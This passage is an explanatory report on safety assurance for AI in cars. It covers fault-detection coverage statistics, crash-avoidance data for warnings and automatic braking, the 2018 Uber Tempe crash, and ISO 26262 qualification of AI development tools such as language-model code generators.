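Engineers often assume a standard coverage figure for conventional checks. The 90% in the steering example comes from an annex to ISO 26262. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) assumes that a safety mechanism covers 99% of faults at ASIL D, 90% at ASIL B and 60% at QM. These numbers are rough, but an engineer can work out which faults a simple check will miss by reading its rule. With a large neural network, engineers have to measure the coverage instead.

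Suppose a model detects 95 of 100 injected faults. The 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 89%, which is below the target for ASIL B, to about 98%, which is above the target for ASIL C. To show 99% coverage with 95% confidence, the model would have to detect 299 faults without a miss, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5%.

Even that calculation assumes that the injected faults resemble real ones in kind and in proportion. Coverage is a share of the failure rate, so common faults count for more than rare ones. A model that detects 99% of frozen signals and 91% of slow drifts would score 95% on an even mixture of the two. If four out of five real faults were drifts, its coverage would be only 92.6%.

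Research datasets often represent faults and healthy operation in far from realistic proportions. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system that reached 99.84% detection accuracy on driving data from Audi, but only for four types of injected fault. Other systems it reviews reached 88–92%. By comparison, the failure analysis for one battery management circuit can list more than 4,000 fault cases, according to *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025). The dataset in *Representative Dataset Generation Framework for AI-based Failure Analysis during real-time Validation* (2026) consists of 18 recordings with a single fault, 30 with two simultaneous faults and 2 from a healthy system. Two healthy recordings are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate of 1%.

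Accuracy also differs from coverage because it counts correct verdicts on healthy parts as well as faulty ones. A model that always reports "healthy" is 90% accurate on a test set with 10% faults, but its coverage is zero. *Detecting faulty lithium-ion cells in large-scale parallel battery packs using current distributions* presents a method that finds faulty cells in a module of 74 parallel cells with 83% accuracy, using only 20 current sensors. The method was trained on simulated data and also performed well on measurements from a real pack. This is useful progress with few sensors, but the 83% can't be used in the single-point fault metric, which requires coverage.

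Another problem is that the metric was designed for random hardware failures. In Compliance warns that probabilities of this kind cannot model systematic failures, such as software faults. A learned model's blind spots are also systematic. An engineer claiming coverage for a learned detector should at least use the lower end of the confidence interval and claim no coverage for fault types the tests left out.

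### Why most alarms can be false

A good detection rate does not make an alarm trustworthy when faults are rare. Suppose a brake component fails in 1 of 10,000 cars each month. A model detects 95% of these failures and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy cars. In a fleet of a million cars, the month goes as follows:

- 100 cars have the fault. The model detects 95 and misses 5.
- 999,900 cars are healthy. The model raises an alarm in 9,999 of them.
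- Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about 1 in 106.

A manufacturer that uses the model for workshop reports pays for 106 inspections to find one fault. That may be worth the money if the inspection is quick and the fault is deadly. If the same alarm switches off emergency braking, nearly 10,000 drivers with sound brakes lose it every month to protect 95. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to just under 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real.

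A second check of the flagged cars helps a lot. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the model's, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. But a second model that reads the same sensors may well repeat the first model's mistakes, so a check that uses a different kind of measurement is better.

The absence of an alarm is much less reliable than it looks. Only about 1 in 198,000 cars that trigger no alarm has the fault, but this is mostly because the fault is rare. Among all cars, only 1 in 10,000 has it.

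Conventional battery management often cannot detect catastrophic failures early enough, according to *Regime-Aware Physics-Guided Early Warning of Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway Using Thermo-Mechanical Signals* (2026), and researchers have tried to find earlier signs in sound, electrical signals and temperature. In *Realistic fault detection of li-ion battery via dynamical deep learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used more than 690,000 charging records from 347 electric cars. Engineers had confirmed battery faults in 55 of the cars. The researchers removed the data from around the time of failure, so a model had to detect the fault days or more before the failure.

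The model learns how a healthy battery's voltage and temperature respond to current and charge level. It then predicts this response for a new charging record, and a large gap between prediction and measurement suggests a fault. Simpler anomaly detectors may flag a healthy battery just because someone charged it in an unusual way, a problem this method avoids.

The model gives a randomly chosen faulty car a higher fault score than a randomly chosen healthy one about 89% of the time. A conventional method that looks for unusual variation did so 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. However, 16% of the cars in the dataset were faulty, while Zhang and colleagues estimated a real fault rate of only 0.038% to 0.075% from reports on 1.2 million electric cars in China. At that rate, they found that the setting with the lowest combined cost of battery faults and inspections caught only about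 half of the faulty cars.

Missing half of the faults is acceptable in a service that tells a manufacturer which cars to inspect, because the service still finds faults that would otherwise go unnoticed. A safety mechanism that missed half would fall far short of the targets above. The 55 faulty cars are also few for testing a model against those targets. Catching all of them would support a detection rate of only about 95%, with 95% confidence, however many charging records each car contributed.

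### A learned estimate of battery charge

The clearest worked example of a safety assessment is *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), from the Swedish research institute RISE. It examines a neural network that estimates how full a car's battery is, which no sensor can measure directly. Conventional software estimates the charge by adding up the current that flows in and out, looking up the charge that matches the battery's resting voltage, or using a physical model of the cell. A neural network can learn the complicated effects of temperature, age and load from data.

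An estimate that is too low can be dangerous because the car may continue charging a full battery. Overcharging can produce heat, break down the electrolyte and, in extreme cases, start thermal runaway, a reaction that heats itself. Skoglund and colleagues associate underestimation with the most severe hazard in their analysis, battery gas in the passenger compartment.

Their design places a simple monitor without AI beside the network. The monitor uses voltage and temperature and can block the charge estimate before an error leads to thermal runaway. This lets engineers assign the strict safety requirements to the monitor, which they can develop and assess under ISO 26262, while the network falls under ISO/PAS 8800. The monitor can take on all of these requirements only if it can intervene whichever way the network might fail. Otherwise the network keeps some of them.

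To find out which ones, Skoglund and colleagues treated the estimator as a sensor. ISO 26262 lists typical sensor failures: readings outside the valid range, constant offsets, readings stuck at a plausible value, and oscillation. They went through the standard's countermeasures and assigned each to the monitor or the network. Three concerns remained for the network:

- Monitoring during driving must detect when the estimate sticks or oscillates.
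- Test patterns with known answers must reveal stuck or offset estimates.
- The system must recognise input readings outside the valid range and respond properly.

Unlike an ordinary sensor, an AI that diagnoses faults depends on training data. The manufacturer has to check whether this data represents the conditions the car will meet and, by monitoring cars in use, whether it still does years later.

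Skoglund and colleagues then tested how an existing network reacts to corrupted inputs. The network estimates the charge from the preceding 300 readings of voltage, current and temperature. Its training data covered six discharge cycles of one type of cell. The computer stores each reading as a 64-bit number, and in each run the researchers fixed one bit at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle. They did this for 62 bit positions in each of the three inputs and compared the estimates with those from uncorrupted data.

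Faults in the voltage readings caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. Bits that determine a number's order of magnitude mattered far more than bits that determine its later digits. The effect also depended on how full the battery was. With a bit stuck at 1, corrupted voltage readings did the most damage below about 44% charge, current readings above about 73%, and temperature readings below about 33%.

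One result shows why such a network is hard to analyse on paper. Bits stuck at 0 changed the temperature readings more than the other inputs, yet the temperature faults changed the charge estimates least. The network evidently gives temperature little weight, but an engineer who looked only at the inputs would have expected the temperature faults to affect the estimates most.

A range check can easily catch some of these faults, because the software scales every input to between 0 and 1. If one particular bit sticks at 1, a reading of 0.7 becomes 1.4, which the check can reject. If a more significant bit sticks at 0, the same reading can become 0.04, which is wrong but within the range. Catching that error requires comparing the reading with earlier ones or with another sensor.

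The tests only partly cover the main hazard. The two error measures, absolute deviation and root mean square error, ignore the direction of the error, so they do not separate dangerous underestimates from overestimates. The data covers only discharging, but overcharging happens while the vehicle is plugged in. The researchers expect similar results for charging but have not tested this. They also left the evaluation of the monitor for later work. A monitor that reads the same voltage sensor as the network would protect poorly against a fault in that sensor, and the network is more sensitive to voltage than to any other input.

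### Range display or charging limit

How much these errors matter depends on what the car does with the estimate. Suppose the battery is 90% full and the network estimates 80%. In a car with a full range of 300 km, the display shows 240 km instead of 270, and the driver stops to charge a little earlier than necessary. An overestimate is worse because it can leave the driver stranded, but the driver can keep a reserve and may notice that the range is falling too fast. The estimate is advisory here because the driver decides how to act on it.

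Suppose the car uses the same estimate to decide when to stop charging. If the error stays at ten percentage points, the estimate is only 90% when the battery is full, so charging continues. Nobody approves this, and the owner is probably asleep. The network is now making an automated decision, even though its parameters have not changed.

The safety requirements for a charge estimate depend on how it is used. *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* gives typical safety goals for a battery pack: no fire (ASIL D), no overcharging (ASIL C) and no excessive discharging (ASIL B). If the charge estimate is the only thing that prevents overcharging, it must meet at least ASIL C. A manufacturer can avoid this with a conventional circuit that stops charging when any cell reaches its maximum voltage, typically 4.2 volts for lithium-ion cells. The strict requirement then applies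 to the circuit, as it does to a simple limiter on braking force, and the network can again be used just to predict range.

That arrangement can fail after the car is sold. In October 2026 Volkswagen recalled nearly 73,000 electric cars because of faulty batteries and said it would limit charging until it had a remedy (Johnson, 2026, *Volkswagen recalls nearly 73,000 EVs due to faulty batteries*). Johnson does not mention AI. But if a manufacturer sets such a limit as a percentage of full charge, the car needs the charge estimate to apply it. The cells reach the new limit well before 4.2 volts, so unless the manufacturer also lowers the voltage threshold, the conventional circuit no longer protects against an underestimate. An estimator designed for the range display then becomes part of a safety measure.

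### Faults that develop slowly

Predictive maintenance means finding a part that is getting worse and acting before it fails. The car industry has been more open to using AI for this than IEC 61508 was in 2010. ISO/TR 9839 (ISO, 2023), a technical report on predictive maintenance for vehicle hardware, names machine learning as a possible method, either in the car or on a remote computer, and refers to TR 5469 for guidance.

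The report fills a gap in ISO 26262, which does not explicitly discuss safety mechanisms that predict failures. It concerns "degrading faults", abnormal conditions that worsen over time and cause no error until they pass a critical threshold. Ordinary wear at the expected rate is not a degrading fault. The report also covers how engineers can include predictive mechanisms in diagnostic coverage and the hardware metrics.

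AI fault diagnosis suits motors because damage often changes their sound or vibration long before they stop. Kilickaya and Eren (2025), in *Padé Approximant Neural Networks for Enhanced Electric Motor Fault Diagnosis*, compared three kinds of neural network on such signals and found that a more flexible type of artificial neuron improved the diagnosis. *Comparison of Deep Recurrent Neural Networks and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also uses sound to detect motor damage. A Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values for each parameter rather than a single one, so its answers can come with a measure of uncertainty. A car could then take protective action on a confident diagnosis and refer a doubtful one to the workshop, provided that engineers have checked that the network's confidence matches how often it is right.

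An early diagnosis is useful only if the reaction also comes in time. ISO adds the time needed to detect a degrading fault to the time needed to reach a safe state or emergency operation. The sum must be shorter than the time the fault takes to become capable of causing a failure. Suppose a damaged bearing in a brake pump takes 60 days to reach that point, and a model detects the damage after 20, leaving 40 days to react. If the model notifies the owner, who takes 50 days to visit a workshop, the pump can fail even though the diagnosis was correct and early.

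A manufacturer that wants to count this diagnosis as a safety mechanism therefore cannot let the owner decide when to have the pump inspected. It could have the car limit its speed 30 days after the alarm if nobody has inspected the pump. That would meet the deadline, but it would also turn the workshop report into an automated decision, and false alarms would slow cars with working pumps if their owners had ignored the message.

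## AI that advises the driver

When AI only advises, the driver can reject bad advice before it affects the car, but must also act on good advice, which takes time. The ability to reject bad advice is the usual argument for limiting AI to advising. A driver can ignore a false collision warning, whereas false braking endangers the driver behind. The time needed to act matters in an emergency, because a collision warning leaves the driver only a second or two. A damaged bearing, by contrast, can leave the car's owner weeks to act on a message.

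### What 1.2 seconds are worth at 50 km/h

A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. Hard braking on a dry road, at 8 m/s², stops it within 13.9² / (2 × 8), or about 12 metres. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 21 metres before the brakes act and stops after about 33 metres in total. If a system reacts in 0.3 seconds, the car travels 4 metres before braking and stops after about 16.

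Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead. If the system brakes, the car stops with almost 9 metres to spare. If the driver brakes instead, they start 4 metres before the pedestrian and the car hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h.

A warning could sound earlier to make up for the driver's slower reaction. For this driver to stop in time, it has to sound when the pedestrian is 33 metres away, 2.4 seconds before the car would reach them. Automatic braking need not start until 1.2 seconds before. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 3.3 metres in 2.4 seconds, so when the warning sounds, the pedestrian may still be on the pavement among people who have no intention of crossing. At 1.2 seconds, the pedestrian is 1.6 metres from the point of collision and probably already on the road. A useful warning therefore requires predicting further ahead than automatic braking does. With the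 same sensors, it will be wrong more often if it is to catch the same share of real dangers.

This arithmetic doesn't prove that automatic braking prevents more crashes, because the perception software may miss the pedestrian, and a good driver often anticipates danger long before any system reacts.

### Rear-end crashes with a warning and with automatic braking

Some cars have only a forward collision warning, while others also brake by themselves. Cicchino's *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning Systems with and without Autonomous Emergency Braking* compared both groups with cars of the same models bought without these options, using police-reported crashes per insured vehicle year in 27 US states from 2010 to 2014. *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), from Cicchino's employer, the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), gives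 the updated results.

A larger comparison comes from PARTS, a partnership in which car makers and NHTSA pool their data. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues linked equipment data for 47 million vehicles to police reports from 13 states.

| Study | Crashes counted | Reduction with warning only | Reduction with warning and automatic braking |
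|---|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, updated | All rear-end crashes | 27% | 50% |
| Cicchino, updated | Rear-end crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |
| Aukema and colleagues | All rear-end crashes | 16% | 49% |
| Aukema and colleagues | Rear-end crashes with injuries | 19% | 53% |

Cars with automatic braking also warn the driver, so the last column shows the combined effect. In the PARTS data, for every 100 rear-end crashes that would happen with neither feature, 84 still happen with a warning alone and 51 with both. Adding braking to the warning prevents about 39% of the remaining crashes. In Cicchino's data the figure is 32%.

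PARTS did not know how far each car had travelled, so it estimated exposure from crashes in which someone else hit the car from behind. The method assumes that a car's own emergency braking does not affect how often it is hit from behind. For each group, the analysts divided the number of cars that hit another car by the number that were hit.

The follow-up study by PARTS (2025) covered 98 million vehicles and 16 states. Among cars with emergency braking, 115,248 hit the car in front and 364,432 were hit from behind, a ratio of 0.32. Among cars without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. Dividing 0.32 by 0.76 gives 0.42, which suggests that emergency braking reduced crashes into the car in front by 58%. After PARTS adjusted for differences such as driver age, weather and model year, the estimate fell to 49%.

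The assumption behind the crash-based method could make automatic braking look more effective than it is if false activations cause more cars with the system to be hit from behind. A check with actual mileage suggests that this effect is small. NHTSA's *PARTS*, an overview of the research, reports a 50% reduction with the mileage method and 48% with the crash-based method.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison between warning and braking was not a controlled experiment on otherwise identical cars. Cars with only a warning may have had older sensors or different buyers, which could explain part of the gap. Few recent models have only a warning, and PARTS stopped analysing them separately for that reason, so newer data cannot settle the question.

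Recent studies show where automatic braking works less well. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) found that it reduced rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries by 55%, but those with serious or fatal injuries by only 42%. PARTS suggests that high speeds and impaired drivers partly explain the difference. *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (IIHS, 2023) found that front crash prevention reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, but those with motorcycles by 41%.

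According to PARTS, pedestrian braking reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only about 9% (95% confidence interval 3% to 14%). The stopping distances above show what braking can achieve if the system recognises the pedestrian in time. The crash data suggest that in many real cases it does not, or that the person appears too late even for a fast system.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found three conditions in which cars with automatic emergency braking make up an unusually large share of the striking cars in rear-end crashes: older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces. These conditions are worth checking for weaknesses in the systems, but the study did not measure how well they worked there.

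Data from heavy trucks don't fit the pattern seen in private cars. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) compared crashes per mile at 62 haulage companies. Trucks with a collision warning had 22% fewer crashes of all kinds than trucks with neither system, while trucks with automatic braking had only 12% fewer. Professional drivers may make better use of warnings, or the companies that bought warning systems may have differed in other ways. The totals also include many kinds of crash that neither system addresses. Still, the results for private cars may not apply to every vehicle and driver.

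### Lane and speed assistance

A lane departure warning beeps or vibrates when the car drifts towards a lane marking. Lane keeping assistance also briefly steers the car back, and lane centring steers continuously. PARTS compared cars with each of these three features to cars with none, counting crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Equipment | Reduction in all such crashes | Reduction in those with moderate or worse injuries |
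|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9% (5.1 to 13.2) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9) |

Only the systems that steer had a statistically significant effect. This is limited evidence for intervention over warning, because the intervals for warning and lane keeping overlap and the true effects could be nearly the same. The study also counted a feature as present even if the driver had switched it off, which PARTS considers a possible reason for the small effects.

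The estimate for fatal crashes is larger but very uncertain. NHTSA used records from 2016 to 2022 and found that models with lane keeping assistance were 24% less likely (interval 2% to 42%) to be in a fatal road-departure crash than models without it. The comparison does not separate the effect of the steering from the effect of the warning.

Advisory speed assistance displays the speed limit and beeps when the car exceeds it. Intervening speed assistance reduces engine power at the limit, though the driver can usually override it by pressing the accelerator harder. A driver travelling at 50 km/h might stop just short of a pedestrian 33 metres away. At 60 km/h, with the same reaction time and brakes, the car would hit the pedestrian at 44 km/h.

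A beep can help a driver who missed the speed limit sign, but it gives no new information to one who is speeding on purpose. A trial with volunteers would be a poor test of either version, because deliberate speeders are probably the least likely to volunteer. Measuring only average speeds would also be inadequate, because they can fall when careful drivers slow down a little, even if the few who drive dangerously fast carry on or switch the system off.

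### Why drivers miss good advice

Drivers learn from experience how far to trust a warning. If a collision warning is right once in five years and false once a week, the driver hears about 260 false warnings for each real one. The driver may sensibly look up and check before braking, but if the check adds one second, the stopping distance at 50 km/h grows from 33 to 47 metres. This effect, called alarm fatigue, can make a warning useless even if the software detects every real danger. Designers can make the warning less sensitive, but then it comes later or misses more real dangers.

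Drivers can also rely on a system too much. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence, including what the driver can see. It can lead a driver to follow a wrong instruction or overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded.

A lamp in the wing mirror can warn the driver of a car in the blind spot. If the lamp misses 5 of 100 cars, a driver who looks over the shoulder also misses 5 of 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same car only once in 400 cases. If the driver stops looking and relies on the lamp, 5 of 100 cars are missed again, as many as when the driver looked but had no lamp. Testing the lamp alone would not reveal this, because the lamp works as well as before.

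Automatic braking can also make drivers careless, but it doesn't depend on their attention at the moment of danger. The crash data include the effect of any such carelessness, at least among the people who drove these cars, and still show a reduction of about half in rear-end crashes.

### When the car drives and a person watches

A collision warning system checks the driver's actions, while partial automation (SAE Level 2) requires the driver to check the car's. The driver formally remains in charge, but by the test for automated decisions the software decides, because a wrong output changes the car's movement before anyone has approved it.

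The driver often has to notice that the system has failed to act. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stopped vehicle, and its software normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s². The software would have to start braking about 129 metres before the vehicle. If it fails to detect the vehicle, the driver has to brake instead, and needs 90 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s². The driver therefore has 39 metres, or 1.4 seconds, to conclude that the car is not going to brake. Drivers who have seen the system brake correctly many times will tend to wait a little longer.

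The PARTS results for lane centring give some indirect evidence on partial automation. There is little sign that adding continuous steering to brief steering corrections prevents more road-departure crashes. The reduction in all such crashes was 4% for cars with both and 5% for cars with brief corrections only. In the earlier study by Aukema and colleagues, the figures were 9% and 8%. The data don't record whether lane centring was on at the time of the crash or was part of a Level 2 system, so the studies can't show whether supervised driving itself is safer or more dangerous.

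In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, open-source driver assistance software that owners add to their cars with a device from comma.ai. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the investigation covers about 30,000 devices. All five crashes involved stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane. Two of the crashes killed three people, and four of the five injured 11 others. NHTSA has confirmed that openpilot was on or engaged in several of the crashes and says the system may not have adequately detected or responded to the vehicles ahead.

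The company advertised "hands free driving for the car you already have", but its fine print required the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. The device also uses a camera to check the driver for signs of distraction or tiredness, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair the system's performance, and says that openpilot is deliberately limited in how hard it can brake.

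Like the brake limiter described earlier, this makes false braking milder, but it leaves the driver to brake hard when a stopped car appears late, which is when a supervisor has the least time to react.

One of the fatal crashes appears to be a collision in Louisiana in February 2026. IT之家 reports that a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. The car was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers. The investigation is still preliminary and has not established a defect. The five crashes show that neither camera monitoring nor a warning in the fine print guarantees that a driver will step in, but without the distance driven, they don't show whether people crash more often with openpilot than without it.

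Trained supervisors miss things too. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating the self-driving company Avride after 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* says the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow or stationary ones, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. One crash caused a minor injury. In August Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software. The company says its incident rate per mile has fallen steadily. Nobody outside the company can easily count the crashes its monitors prevented, so outsiders can't judge from these 16 failures how good the monitors are overall.

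### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo, and Uber's software had been driving it for 19 minutes. An operator sat in the driver's seat to intervene if needed. The US agency that investigates major transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. Lidar, which appears in the table, is a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

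| Time before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" in the lidar data and did not predict that she would enter the car's path |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
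| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road.

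Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. If a crash was still avoidable after that, the car would brake at up to 7 m/s². If not, it would only slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. According to a preliminary NTSB report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018), emergency braking was disabled "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

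Suppressing the brakes was itself an automated decision, and the system did not alert the operator when it made it. An alert sounded a second later, 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the crash, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

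An alert when the suppression began, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come too late for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react. At 72 km/h, such a driver needs about 55 metres to stop, so a useful alert had to come roughly 2.7 seconds before impact. At that point the software still predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. The design could therefore work only if the operator was already watching the road and spotted the danger without help. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

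Removing the one-second delay before braking would have helped, but would not have solved the problem alone. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the emergency. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h. But Uber also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 50 to 55 km/h.

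The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had these switched off while its own software was driving. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection. Uber had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, and the company rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether operators were paying attention.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It called her long distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of vigilance from watching a system that usually works. A company that can expect this effect should not treat a lone operator as a reliable replacement for emergency braking. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo systems available again, put a second operator in the car, monitored operators in real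 time, and let its software brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash.

### When a driver's veto helps and when it harms

In other cases, the driver should have the last word because they have information the car lacks and time to act on it. At roadworks, lane keeping assistance may follow the old white markings instead of the temporary yellow ones. The driver can see which ones apply, and the steering force is small enough to overcome with one hand. Speed assistance may read a 30 km/h sign on an exit road while the car is on the motorway at 120 km/h. The driver can ignore mistaken advice, but if the system slows the car and the driver cannot overrule it, the traffic behind has to react to the mistake.

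In TR 5469's black-ice example, the car has data about the ice, but the driver who takes over doesn't know about it. Suppose the driver speeds up from 30 km/h to 50 km/h. If the car can slow by only 1 m/s² on the ice, its braking distance grows from 35 metres to 96. The technical report uses the example to show that a human supervisor may not reduce the risk enough and can add to it.

A message such as "ice ahead" would give the missing information to the driver, who would have time to read it because the car is already moving slowly. The manufacturer could also design the veto so that the driver can slow down further at any time but must confirm before the car speeds up on a road where its sensors have detected ice.

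## AI used only as a development tool

Engineers use some AI tools only during development, to draft hazard analyses, write code, generate tests or label images. TR 5469 puts these tools at levels B1 and B2. Although they never enter the car, they can contribute to a crash by introducing an error into the product or failing to find an existing one.

Suppose an engineer asks a language model to write the braking rule from the earlier four-step example, which requests full braking when the distance divided by the closing speed is below 1.2 seconds. The car's electronics supply the speed in km/h, but the generated code doesn't convert it to metres per second. At 50 km/h, the rule should trigger 17 metres before an obstacle. Without the conversion, it triggers at 60 metres, so the car brakes hard for a queue the driver was about to slow down for gently, and the driver behind may not stop in time.

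A second tool that writes tests can miss this error. If it places an obstacle at 15 metres, the test passes, because the correct code and the faulty code both brake at that distance. They behave differently only when the obstacle is between 17 and 60 metres away. Engineers have weeks to think of such a test, but if they fail to, every car of that model gets the error.

### Tool confidence levels

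Clause 11 of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (ISO 26262-8, 2018) deals with this risk. It covers confidence in software tools of any kind, including compilers and test programs.

Engineers first describe how they will use the tool. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools* lists the details they need: the tool's identity, its configuration, the use case, the environment it runs in and the highest ASIL of the software it helps to make. The evaluation applies only to the use they describe.

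They then rate the tool impact (TI). According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials*, TI1 applies if engineers can argue that a tool malfunction could not affect safety in either of the two ways above. TI2 applies otherwise. A tool that only formats meeting notes is TI1. The code generator and the test generator are TI2.

Tool error detection (TD) rates the measures that would catch the tool's mistakes. TD1 means high confidence that these measures will prevent or detect wrong output, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else. TD3 is the safe choice when nobody has made a case for TD1 or TD2. It does not mean "low", as *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, an article in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, points out. Claiming TD1 requires strong evidence.

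Impact and detection together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

TCL1 is the best result, and a tool at that level needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, engineers have to qualify the tool, and the standard offers four methods:

- evidence from earlier use of the tool for similar work
- an assessment of how the tool's maker developed it
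- validation, which means testing the tool itself
- development of the tool according to a safety standard

The ASIL matters only at this last step. At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends validating the tool and developing it to a safety standard, but only recommends the other two methods.

A tool's TCL depends partly on whether engineers would catch its mistakes, so an unreliable tool can be at TCL1 if they do, and a good one can be at TCL3 if nobody checks it. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1?* calls it a misconception that every tool should reach TCL1. The goal is a development process in which engineers can trust that their tools neither introduce errors nor miss them.

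### Brake-control code with and without independent tests

Suppose a team gives the braking requirement to a language model, skims the code, and has the same model write tests, all of which pass. The tool impact is TI2. The tests add little assurance, because a model that misread the unit in the requirement may expect the same wrong result in its tests. Skimming might reveal the error, but the team has no evidence of how often it does. Tool error detection is therefore rated TD3, which together with TI2 gives a tool confidence level of TCL3.

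The team must now qualify the language model, and none of the four methods fits well. Makers of general-purpose language models don't develop them to a functional safety standard. Validation on sample tasks is weak evidence of how the model will perform on the next one, because a small change in the wording of a request can produce different code. Experience from earlier use loses its value when the provider updates the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies hazard analysis to an AI tool for safety engineers, lists related hazards, such as unlogged requests to the model, or two documents that come from different model versions with no indication of this.

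A second team uses the same model. Before seeing the code, another engineer writes tests from the requirement, with obstacles at 16, 18 and 59 metres. A conventional program checks the code against programming rules, and a reviewer compares it with the requirement line by line. The tool impact is still TI2. If the team can show that these steps catch nearly all errors, it can claim TD1. This gives TCL1, so the model needs no qualification. With weaker evidence, the result is TD2 and TCL2.

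As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 of 1,000 generated functions contain a dangerous error and review catches half of them, leaving 25. If independent tests catch 90% of those, two or three remain. If the model writes its own tests and they catch only 40%, 15 remain. Clause 11 doesn't define "high" confidence numerically, so an assessor has to decide whether two or three are few enough.

ISO 26262 already requires tests and reviews for code that people write, but the second team may still have extra work because a model can write code faster than people can review it. A team that saves time on writing may also be tempted to spend less time on checking.

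According to its scope, ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods, so engineers have only the general rules of clause 11. The planned TS 22440 series should fill part of this gap. Its scope, as published by BSI, includes AI that helps to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions.

According to *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), an annex to the requirements part addresses the qualification of AI tools. Siddique doubts that this is enough, because the same tool can improve or degrade an engineer's work depending on how the engineer uses it, and proposes qualifying the whole workflow instead. Clause 11 already does this in part, since the TD rating concerns the checks around the tool, but it does not consider how a tool's output changes the way a reviewer thinks.

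### Hazard analyses and requirements

Engineers can detect a tool's mistakes more easily in some outputs than in others. They can read a hazard analysis, and a computer can check code or a lookup table against a specification, but nobody can fully check millions of training labels or the weights of a neural network.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases from industrial hazard analyses, all about a car whose motor drives it forward unintentionally. The paper tests nine language models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of the cases. Each model saw three solved examples and then had to describe the hazard and choose the severity, exposure and controllability classes that determine the ASIL.

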